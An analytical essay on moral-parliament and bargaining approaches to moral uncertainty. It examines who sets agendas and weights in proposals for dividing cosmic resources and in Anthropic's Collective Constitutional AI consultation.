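The idea of a moral parliament began as advice for one person with doubts about morality. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all this and still be unsure whether she has to give up the meal, because she doesn't know how much she owes distant strangers.

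Someone unsure which moral theory is right could follow the one they find most likely, but their choice would then depend on how they count theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, and 10% in egoism, the view that people should serve their own interests. If this person divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the most likely theory.

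The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. Ten versions of utilitarianism with nine delegates each can vote together, just as 90 delegates for a single version would.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner.

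| Theory | Delegates | Acceptable dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Human and vertebrate welfare count | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

The linguine is acceptable to 50 delegates, more than either alternative. Newberry and Ord nonetheless expect the parliament to choose the curry, because sixty delegates would strongly object to the pie and ten to the linguine, but none to the curry. Their prediction is a plausible guess, since they don't specify a model of bargaining.

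Newberry and Ord's preferred voting rule, proportional chances voting, gives delegates a reason to compromise. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a majority has to worry about what the minority votes for, and both may gain by agreeing on something else. But the lottery could select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord would therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a lottery, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice the trick, but someone who imagines a parliament can assume that the delegates don't.

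### Where the agenda comes from

Newberry and Ord leave the parliament's agenda to common sense. They say a person should convene it when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly well defined. Their approach takes the list of options as given, as do the rival approaches they discuss. Delegates may suggest new options while they negotiate, but only on the motion being debated.

That is reasonable for Kira, who has no motive to manipulate a decision about her own dinner. But if a parliament made decisions for other people, whoever wrote the motions would have much the same power as a convener or committee chair.

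Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament can produce a majority cycle like the one among X, Y and Z, so someone could choose the winner by leaving out one of the options.

The main rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, avoids such cycles. Choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for an option. The person multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in the theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. But this requires a common scale for theories that may have nothing in common. It also lets a theory with very little credence determine the decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord think that inconsistency across choices is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

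### Bargaining instead of voting

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with Nash bargaining and use each theory's credence as its bargaining weight, which is the exponent on its gain over the fallback. Dividing a theory into identical copies then makes no difference. If a theory's gain is *x*, copies with credences of 20% and 10% contribute *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.1, the same as the *x*^0.3 from a single theory with 30%.

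The fallback is harder to justify here than in a negotiation between states, because imaginary delegates cannot walk out. Besides the random dictator, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory its worst available outcome, or using whatever would happen if the person did nothing. They suggest choosing a fallback that makes the whole approach give satisfactory answers, which lets the person who builds the model choose the fallback by looking at the results.

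The choice of fallback, the outcome if the theories' delegates fail to agree, can matter more than the credences. Suppose someone has 99% credence in theory T1, which scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, and 1% credence in T2, which scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the fallback is worth 0 on both theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a lottery with a 99% chance of A. But if the fallback is worth −100 on T1 and 0 on T2, the formula selects B with certainty, because failing to agree would be so bad by T1's standards that its delegates accept the option it scores lower.

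Some theories cannot take part. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. A theory that judges a gamble only by its worst possible outcome does not fit. Lloyd notes in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that some versions of deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions, do not fit either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the restriction "a little awkward" and don't know how to remove it. Someone would have to recast these theories to give them seats, and their supporters might not recognise the result.

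### A hopeless option that changes the winner

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans. The scores below are theirs, and the products are calculated here from those scores, assuming that Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and that the fallback gives each theory its worst score on the list. With equal credences, the option with the largest product of gains over the fallback wins.

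| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Product without a4 | Product with a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| a3: eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| a4: migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 | | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Without a4, the rat research, the fallback is worth 10 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory, and a3 wins. Adding a4 lowers the all-species fallback to −50, and a1 wins. No lottery among the applications does better in either case. The rat research cannot win the grant, since both theories rate a1 and a3 above it. But including it makes the all-species delegates so keen to reach an agreement that the difference between a1 and a3 hardly matters to them. Someone who favoured the humans-only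 theory could therefore help it just by encouraging a terrible application.

Some versions of maximising expected choiceworthiness have the same weakness. If Abdullah rescales each theory's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0, then adds up each option's scores, including a4 changes the winner from a3 to a1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt address this by calculating the fallback only from undominated options, those that no other option, or lottery among options, can improve on for one theory without making another worse off. This excludes a4, so the fallback does not change and a3 wins.

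The remedy stops working if one theory ranks the terrible option highly. Suppose the rat research would help enough migraine sufferers to score 11 on the humans-only theory. It would then be the best option on that theory and no longer dominated, so it would count towards the fallback, and a1 would win again. A convener who wanted to manipulate the result would only need an option that one theory ranks slightly above the others and another theory ranks far below them.

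### One decision or two

The answer can also depend on whether the delegates consider two decisions separately or together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

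| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian delegates care mostly about the donation, and the common-sense delegates care mostly about the killing. If they bargain over both decisions at once, each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. Jenny then lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, neither side has anything to trade, so Jenny tosses a coin for each and scores an average of 0 under both theories.

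Bundling issues helps everyone here, whereas in Ali and colleagues' model it helped the agenda setter. A rule requiring separate decisions would prevent trades like Jenny's.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem because nobody can plan a whole life at once, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. This was one reason their 2019 draft tentatively preferred a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they found the bargaining approach neither clearly better nor clearly worse, according to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025).

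Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest grouping all the decisions the person can make now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should. The suggestion works less well for an assembly, because an assembly can decide only what its remit allows. Whoever wrote the remit would determine which trades were possible.

Lloyd handles the problem by letting the delegates make contracts about later decisions. Suppose two theories each control 50 units of money now and will each receive 50 more later. Each unit of money can buy one unit of D or E now, and one unit of E or F later. The first theory values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, while the second values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If each theory always buys what it values most, the total value is 750 on each theory. If they agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, the total rises to 1,100 on each.

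The side that waits has to trust that the contract will still apply, and in Lloyd's version it may not. If the person's credences change, the delegates recalculate the contracts as if the person had always held the new credences, so that nobody is bound by beliefs they have abandoned. This makes sense for one person, but in a public assembly, a party that had made concessions in return for a later benefit could lose that benefit along with its seats.

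### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the search for a fallback by giving each theory a share of the person's resources. If Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, the first theory's delegates control 60% of her donations and the second's control 40%. The delegates can make a deal, and the fallback is that each side spends its own share as it wishes. Lloyd starts from the same division of resources. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) gives a less formal version.

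Letting each theory spend its own share of the money as the fallback protects cautious theories, which do badly when the fallback is a random dictator. In an example of Lloyd's, a risk-averse theory with 60% credence gets about half of the money under a random dictator fallback, but 60% if each side can spend its own share.

The delegates depart from the proportional split when both sides prefer another option. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and another on which creating people is wrong. If half of her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the two cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues' delegates instead agree to give everything to malaria prevention, which both sides consider better than nothing. But if fertility treatment and contraception are the only options, Jane's money achieves nothing by either theory's standards.

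For choices that can't be split, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. Someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, and then choose the option most likely to win it.

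Reachable galaxies are easy to divide proportionally, but a decision to send the first probes may not be. A proportional scheme for space would need a separate rule for decisions that can't be divided, and someone would have to say which decisions those are.

### Who assigns the credences?

Somebody must assign credences to moral theories before voting or bargaining can begin. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether these should be the credences a person has or the ones the evidence supports. They argue that people should be reasonably unsure of their moral views, but do not otherwise discuss which credences a person ought to have.

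Giving a theory a little credence instead of none can change the whole outcome. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the Builders' values and 40% in the Devotees', and the fallback is to leave space untouched. The Nash solution gives the Builders 60 units and the Devotees 40. If the person also gives the Preservers' values 0.1% credence, all 100 units stay untouched, because the Preservers have no reason to accept anything but the fallback. With a proportional fallback, the same 0.1% would give the Preservers a tenth of a unit. So under some fallbacks, deciding which theories get any credence gives more power over the outcome than deciding how many seats each gets.

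Plant points out that if further study of ethics is likely to shift a person's credence from one theory to another, the delegates who expect to lose influence will oppose it. Lloyd reaches a different conclusion by assuming that each delegate is certain of their own theory. They all expect an infallible source to prove them right, so they all support consulting it if doing so takes few enough resources. Real advocates know that study can reduce confidence in their theory even if it is right, so Plant's worry seems more relevant to a public body that controls its own research budget.

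### Turning beliefs into seats

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, an online simulation for donors, shows that filling a parliament takes many judgements. Users assign seats to worldviews, and the tool scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects under each worldview. Each worldview is a set of numbers for five components: who matters, when they live, whether preventing harm matters more than doing good, what makes outcomes valuable and how much risk is acceptable.

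The designers had to choose those numbers. Their Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full moral weight and other animals none. A Kantian who disagreed could change the settings, but anyone who kept the defaults would give seats to the designers' interpretation of Kant. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that there are several plausible ways to represent many worldviews, and that deontology may not suit the format because it may be more about which acts are permissible than how much value they produce.

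The team also built a parliament to represent the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism and 3.5% with deontology. The survey's categories didn't match the tool's worldviews exactly, so the team had to interpret the answers to assign seats. For instance, they gave egalitarianism many seats to represent people who focus on the treatment of animals.

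The wording of a survey used to allocate seats can exclude a theory. Suppose every member of a group has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in deontology. Deontology gets no seats if members are asked which view they identify with most, but 10% of the seats if they are asked for their credences.

The results also depended on the decision rule, even with the same seats and nine projects. The rule of following the most popular theory favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and a proportional marketplace spread the money most widely.

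Factual assumptions mattered too. In a separate test, the team gave every worldview equal representation and multiplied the assumed scale of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats, by ten. The campaign went from performing poorly to being a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Equal representation also brings back the problem of the two churches.

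The Moral Parliament Tool offers five ready-made parliaments. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising* says some users may not know how to specify their credences. Those users may well accept someone else's choice of seats.

### From one person to the public

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues have adapted the tool to simulate democratic deliberation about healthcare spending. In a public parliament, credences stand for the shares of a population that support each theory, or for the weight that the parliament's designers think each group deserves. The same mathematics can be used, but it needs a different justification. A public parliament that gives a theory no credence leaves that theory's supporters without representation, whereas an individual who does so may be making a mistake. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*,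 compare public reason liberalism, which holds that political decisions must be justifiable to the people they bind, with theories of what a morally uncertain individual should do.

Changing the weights for each decision would give the designers even more power. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either one patient or a supply of insulin. The insulin might save many more lives, but only if a military blockade continues, which the robot cannot reliably predict. They propose reducing utilitarianism's weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

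If a theory's weight can differ from one option to another, an option can win even though every theory prefers a different one. For example, suppose utilitarianism scores two options at 10 and 9, and deontology scores them at 2 and 1, so both theories prefer the first. If the theories have equal weight for the second option, its average score is 5. But if utilitarianism's weight is only 10% for the first option, that option's average is 2.8, and it loses.

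Szabo and Modgil argue that this is not necessarily a flaw, because some of the scores may be unreliable. That defence is reasonable when a robot has good evidence about its own limitations. But in a parliament dividing galaxies, almost any prediction about the distant future could be unreliable, and whoever judged their reliability could overrule a unanimous vote.

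## Who sets the menu in proposals for sharing cosmic resources

Most proposals for dividing space rely on trade, auctions, regional division, predictions of what people would want, or an international convention, rather than assigning credences to moral theories. Somebody still has to choose the parties, the options and the order of decisions.

### Trading near resources for distant ones

In Forethought's essay on moral trade, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. They think the most likely way to reach one is for people with different values to trade. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve beautiful regions. Groups might also differ in how much they care about the solar system, how long they are willing to wait, and how they feel about risks, such as the risk that aliens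 have already settled a distant galaxy.

The gains from trade depend on who trades with whom. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values are closer to each other's than to Claudia's, yet each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. Whoever decides which groups meet can therefore affect what each group gains.

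In Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, no one convenes the parties, who are whoever holds power when trading begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be among their views. Trade can't help that view if none of the parties holds it.

### Auctions and tradable claims

In an auction, the seller decides who may bid, what they pay with and how large the lots are. If the 10 billion reachable galaxies sold for as much as all the world's present wealth, roughly $500 trillion, the average price would be $50,000 per galaxy. Someone with $5,000 could buy a tenth of a galaxy, and a billionaire could buy 20,000. If the seller offered only clusters of a thousand galaxies, most people could bid only by pooling their money. If the seller instead gave everyone the same number of vouchers to bid with, present wealth would matter much less,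 at least until people started selling vouchers.

An auction that sold galaxies very cheaply might not last. A later government could call the sale unfair and reverse it.

Plan A raises similar questions about resale. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares the plan's tradable claims to post-Soviet privatisation in Russia. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. According to the critique, Plan A's team has considered a waiting period before people may sell their claims. The critic prefers a ban on sales because resources could determine how long people live, and a person with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one.

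The epilogue also describes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The critic expects people to game such a scheme. It would also give a lot of power to whoever defined altruism.

### Does a market need an agenda?

Trade has an advantage over a vote because nobody has to approve a list of possible trades, so a group that a convener left out of the talks could still make an offer. But trade still needs an agenda setter, because somebody must first settle who counts as an owner, what each owner has and what they may sell.

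An example in *Stratified Utopia* shows why initial ownership matters. "Mundane" values, such as raising a family or protecting a sacred site, mostly concern resources near Earth. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, mostly concern the much larger resources far away. The mundane side gets 100 points from having all the near resources and 1 from having all the distant ones, and the exotic side's scores are the reverse. In the essay, each side starts with half of everything. The last two rows below change that assumption.

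| What the exotic side owns at first | What they trade | Mundane score | Exotic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the near, half of the distant | Its near half for the other distant half | 100 | 100 |
| None of the near, half of the distant | Nothing | 100.5 | 50 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 101 | 0 |

In the second row, the exotic side badly wants the other half of the distant resources, which is worth only half a point to the mundane side that owns it. But the exotic side has nothing the mundane side wants in return.

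Rules about use also restrict what people can buy. Suppose owners must develop a star system within a century or lose it. The Preservers could then bid for star systems like anyone else, but they couldn't keep them empty, which is what they want. The unresolved questions MacAskill lists in Forethought's essay on practical steps include how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, and which resources people should govern collectively.

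He also asks whether future generations and digital people should receive shares. The critique of Plan A suggests treating clones as a single entity to stop anyone from gaining shares by copying themselves.

If nobody settles these questions, MacAskill thinks the rule could well be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. A market could begin that way without anyone convening it, but only those who had grabbed resources early enough would have anything to sell.

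A few little-known people may settle the terms for sharing cosmic resources. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and he thinks an advocate might get it adopted with little opposition. Few officials expect rapid space settlement soon, so few would contest the wording.

### Dividing space into layers

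*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the cosmos into shells around Earth. The innermost would be much like today's world, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. In the next shells out, people would live for centuries. Beyond those, they would live in machine bodies, and further out still, in simulations. The outermost shells would be devoted to exotic values, and might contain nothing that a person today would recognise as a society.

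The author argues that markets, war, bargaining, an autocrat with mixed values, or an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes could each lead to this division. If so, the choice of procedure would matter less than usual. But the argument requires that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, still want different resources when the division happens, and can make the division last. The author puts the overall chance at about 5%.

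Somebody would also have to draw the boundaries. One reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. The author thought this bargain was plausible but not certain.

The author also wants firewalls to keep information in the outer shells, including arguments and offers of trade, from reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. People in the inner shells couldn't ask for a different division, because they wouldn't know about the one they had. To make up for this, the author would move people outwards when they die if they would endorse the move on reflection, which someone else would have to judge.

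Some disputes can't be solved by moving people apart or giving them more galaxies. A commenter points out that one person may see wild nature as full of suffering while another sees life in an AI-managed environment as torture. The author thinks such conflicts are rare and that disputes over sacred sites are more common. For example, some people hope for a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, but clearing the site for one could mean losing the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which many others hold sacred.

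### Extrapolating people's wishes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would look for where those wishes overlap. Yudkowsky would start from all humans and weight them equally. The extrapolated humans could then decide to use other weights or consider other beings.

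The parties are the members of the initial population. Animals and digital minds would count only if the extrapolated humans wanted them to. The choice of initial population might not matter much if everyone, after enough thought, would want to give weight to everyone else's wishes, because one person's extrapolated wishes would then lead to much the same outcome as all of humanity's.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt that people would converge like this. If morality is subjective, someone has to choose the method of reflection, including how to resolve contradictions in a person's preferences, how much weight to give initial intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive and how far people may end up from their starting point. Many people might also want limits on their reflection, so that it could never overturn their religion or environmentalism. A designer who allowed such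 limits could get a very different result from one who didn't, even with the same population.

The order of steps could matter too, because people who reflect alone and then combine their conclusions may reach a different result from people who hear one another's arguments first.

### A convention with a deadline

In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes an international convention to govern an intelligence explosion, a period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had begun. The United States, having committed to this in advance, would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host talks. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing AI models. The delegates would help draft treaties on space resources, the rights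 of digital beings, new weapons and any other issues that had come up.

The experts would therefore choose the date, and the entry conditions would determine who the parties are. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", because a plan that gave other countries more power would be much harder to get adopted. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States wrote almost entirely.

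MacAskill wants the talks to happen before any country is far more powerful than all the others, which would protect the weaker delegations. But he also assumes that the United States is more than a month ahead, so it could pause development for the month of talks without losing its lead. If the talks failed, it would resume development while still ahead. In Ali and colleagues' model, a deadline like this strengthens whoever controls the proposals, although MacAskill's month could be extended. The freedom to combine issues has the same effect in the model. MacAskill would combine them because they will arise at about the same time, they affect one another, and some will be new.

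The link to Ali and colleagues' model is an inference that MacAskill doesn't make. The model also assumes that voters can reject a proposal, so delegates who may only offer "input" would have even less protection than the model's voters.

### What a majority can ban or leave unfunded

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn about bans on things that a minority values highly. Such a ban can pass even if it does far more harm than good. Suppose the Builders and Preservers would each gain 1 point from banning temples in space, and the Devotees would lose 50. The ban would pass by two votes to one.

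The order of decisions could change this. If the Devotees already owned some star systems outright, the other two parties would have to pay them to give up their temples, and a gain of 2 points wouldn't cover the Devotees' loss of 50. If the vote came first, the Devotees would have to buy an exemption, which they could do only if the rules let someone sell one.

A majority can also neglect a minority's goals without banning anything. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a scenario in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good. But if they all choose the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it, so everyone is 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

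Each person would rather let others pay for shared goods. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for shared goods that they vote for. It acknowledges that a minority might be taxed for goods it doesn't care about while the goods it prefers get no money. Voluntary contracts would avoid this, but Forethought finds free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone could even alter their own mind to stop valuing the shared good, so that they have no reason to pay for it.

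Who is invited to negotiate can determine which shared good gets funded. Suppose each person has one unit to spend, and values a unit spent on copies of themselves at 1, on their nation's glory at 0.8 and on pleasure for anyone at 0.11. These values come from an example in Forethought's work on moral diversity. Ten people from ten nations would agree to fund pleasure, which gives each of them 1.1 instead of the 1 they would get from funding copies of themselves. If the convener leaves one person out, funding pleasure gives the other nine only 0.99 each, so they do better by funding copies of themselves. If the ten people come from two nations, five from each, they do best by funding their own nation's glory, which gives each of them 4.

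MacAskill connects governance of the future to voting theory. He criticises plurality voting because it collects so little information, and prefers approval voting or Schulze's method. He also argues that early choices of procedure could last, because changing a procedure changes who has power.

### How many people should hold power?

Forethought used a 2026 model of moral diversity to examine how many powerholders would give the future the best chance of going well. The model has three types of people. Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures in Buddhism, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. Rivals want just as many resources for an incompatible goal. Easygoers, who are much more common, care about the Milky Way but not much about what happens far beyond it.

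The model assumes an auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap distant ones. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal wealth on average, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

*B*/(*R* + *B*)

For example, two bodhisattvas and three rivals would achieve 40%. If *p* is the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and *q* the proportion who are rivals, a large group achieves *p*/(*p* + *q*) on average. A small group usually achieves less, because it may contain no bodhisattvas.

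Forethought also considers destroyers, who would wipe out all the value if they could. The table applies the model to one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and the last column adds one destroyer per 100,000.

| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
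| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Nobody knows the real proportions. Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying rough guesses for the shares of people with enough commitment, a good way of reflecting, and the right initial intuitions. The result ranges from one in four to one in a million.

Forethought estimates that 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders would be best. The benefits of finding rare bodhisattvas and of funding shared goods level off at around a million. But about 10,000 people would be enough to include some who would search widely for neglected moral insights, and beyond that number the risk of destroyers starts to outweigh the benefits.

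The author acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on guesses and assumes that, under the correct moral view, the value of resources is proportional to their quantity. The author also acknowledges that the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The author's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the range suggests.

The model also assumes that any two powerholders differ as much as two people chosen at random from the world's population. Ten thousand employees of one AI company would probably be much more alike. A convener could therefore admit the recommended number of people and still exclude most value systems.

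Calling one group bodhisattvas is also a moral judgement. In the three-party example, the Builders closely resemble the bodhisattvas, and Forethought suggests that people who want to keep space pristine, like the Preservers, could be rivals. The Preservers would call themselves the bodhisattvas and the Builders the rivals.

### Keeping out destroyers

Destroyers are a reason for some gatekeeping. With 100,000 powerholders, screening out every destroyer would raise the average value in the table from 18% to 50%. The gain would be nearly as large even if screening also removed half of the other people at random. But if it removed half of the bodhisattvas and none of the rivals, perhaps because the bodhisattvas' views sounded strange, the average would rise only to about a third.

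Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much. Someone could conceivably do it by starting a wasteful race through space or by triggering vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys all particles. The other powerholders could probably foresee the danger and demand verifiable commitments before anyone left the solar system.

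Another approach is to admit people with any values but prevent certain acts. In Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that stopped its colony from stealing resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves. Punishing offenders afterwards wouldn't work, because news of a crime might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies.

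This scheme screens acts rather than people, but someone must still write the list of banned acts, and Forethought does not say who. A list that is too long and too hard to change could prevent moral progress indefinitely, but if it were too easy to change, someone could rewrite it to suit themselves. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only a narrow code.

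### Value systems that are cheap to satisfy

There may be little reason to exclude most value systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a tiny fraction of all resources would be enough for a nearly ideal future by the standards of many views, and they recommend providing that fraction. If 1,000 such value systems each needed a whole galaxy, they would use one ten-millionth of the 10 billion galaxies within reach. A convener unsure whether to admit them could do so and still leave almost as much for everyone else.

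The argument doesn't cover groups whose wants grow in proportion to resources, since every galaxy they receive is one that somebody else wanted. It also doesn't cover groups that care about what others do. Satisfying a group that wants no suffering anywhere could mean restricting what everyone else does with their galaxies, even though the group needs none of its own.

Groups that can be satisfied with few resources are easy to exploit. If a group would be content with one galaxy and gets nothing without a deal, a gatekeeper can demand that it give up its claim to thousands of others in exchange for admission. The group's members might accept and be glad they did, even though the gatekeeper would have lost almost nothing by admitting them unconditionally.

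## How public input on AI values is filtered

AI companies have asked people which values their models should follow, though nobody has yet asked the public how to divide the galaxies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation that the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose the better of two responses. Members of the public suggested principles and voted on them, and the researchers used the results to train an experimental model.

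Huang and colleagues say the method may be a step towards a fair process, because every participant could vote and express views equally. But the researchers made most of the decisions about what participants would consider and how their votes would be used.

| Stage | Who chose | What remained | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | How the company itself should be run |
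| Participants | Researchers, through a survey company | 1,002 US adults | Other countries, and people who hadn't followed generative AI |
| Seed statements | Researchers | 21 examples | Other possible starting points |
| Suggestions | Participants | 1,127 statements | Ideas that nobody thought to submit |
| Moderation | Researchers | 275 statements | Duplicates, nonsense, offensive or unclear statements, and demands that a constitution couldn't meet |
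| Cut-off | Researchers, using 38,252 votes | 95 ideas | More than half of the 275 statements |
| Merging and rewording | Researchers | 75 principles | How many people had suggested each idea |

### Choosing the participants and the first statements

The sample matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without these questions attracted more spam. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is much easier than meeting both conditions, so the filter probably removed many people who knew something about chatbots and might later have to deal with them.

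The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without seeds were often confused and suggested things outside the scope of the process. Seven of the seeds came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers tried to include a range of views, such as protecting free speech even when content is offensive and putting the needs of marginalised communities first.

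Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, since participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. The final list gives this view some support, because nine of the 21 seeds reached it in some form, about the same rate as for all statements. Five of the seven seeds from Anthropic's constitution reached it, but seven is too few to say much. The comparison also doesn't show whether the seeds influenced what participants thought to suggest. Testing that would require another consultation with different seeds.

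The researchers removed about three-quarters of the submissions during moderation, using criteria they had set in advance. They reworded unclear statements when they could. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. That made sense for training this model, but it also meant participants couldn't use the vote to ask for a different kind of system.

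### How the consensus score works

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus, by multiplying the rates of agreement in the groups. For a statement *s* and two groups, A and B, the formula is

score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

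where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group would vote "agree".

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. That is far below the cut-off of 0.723, even though about 76% of all participants agree. To reach the cut-off, a statement needs just over 85% agreement in each group if both agree at the same rate, or at least 72.3% in one group if everyone in the other agrees. A "pass" counts against a statement as much as a "disagree", because only agreement raises the score.

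Multiplying is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only the people whom the software recognises as a group. Suppose 5% of participants reject a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily. If the software puts them in a third group of their own, the score is zero.

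The score also gives a group much more power to block principles than to get its own adopted. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and not drawing on established results in social choice theory. The method doesn't guarantee, for example, that every sufficiently large group will get at least some of the principles it wants. If everyone in the smaller group supports a principle but only half of the larger group does, the score is 0.5 and the principle fails. Every principle that matters particularly to the smaller group could fail this way.

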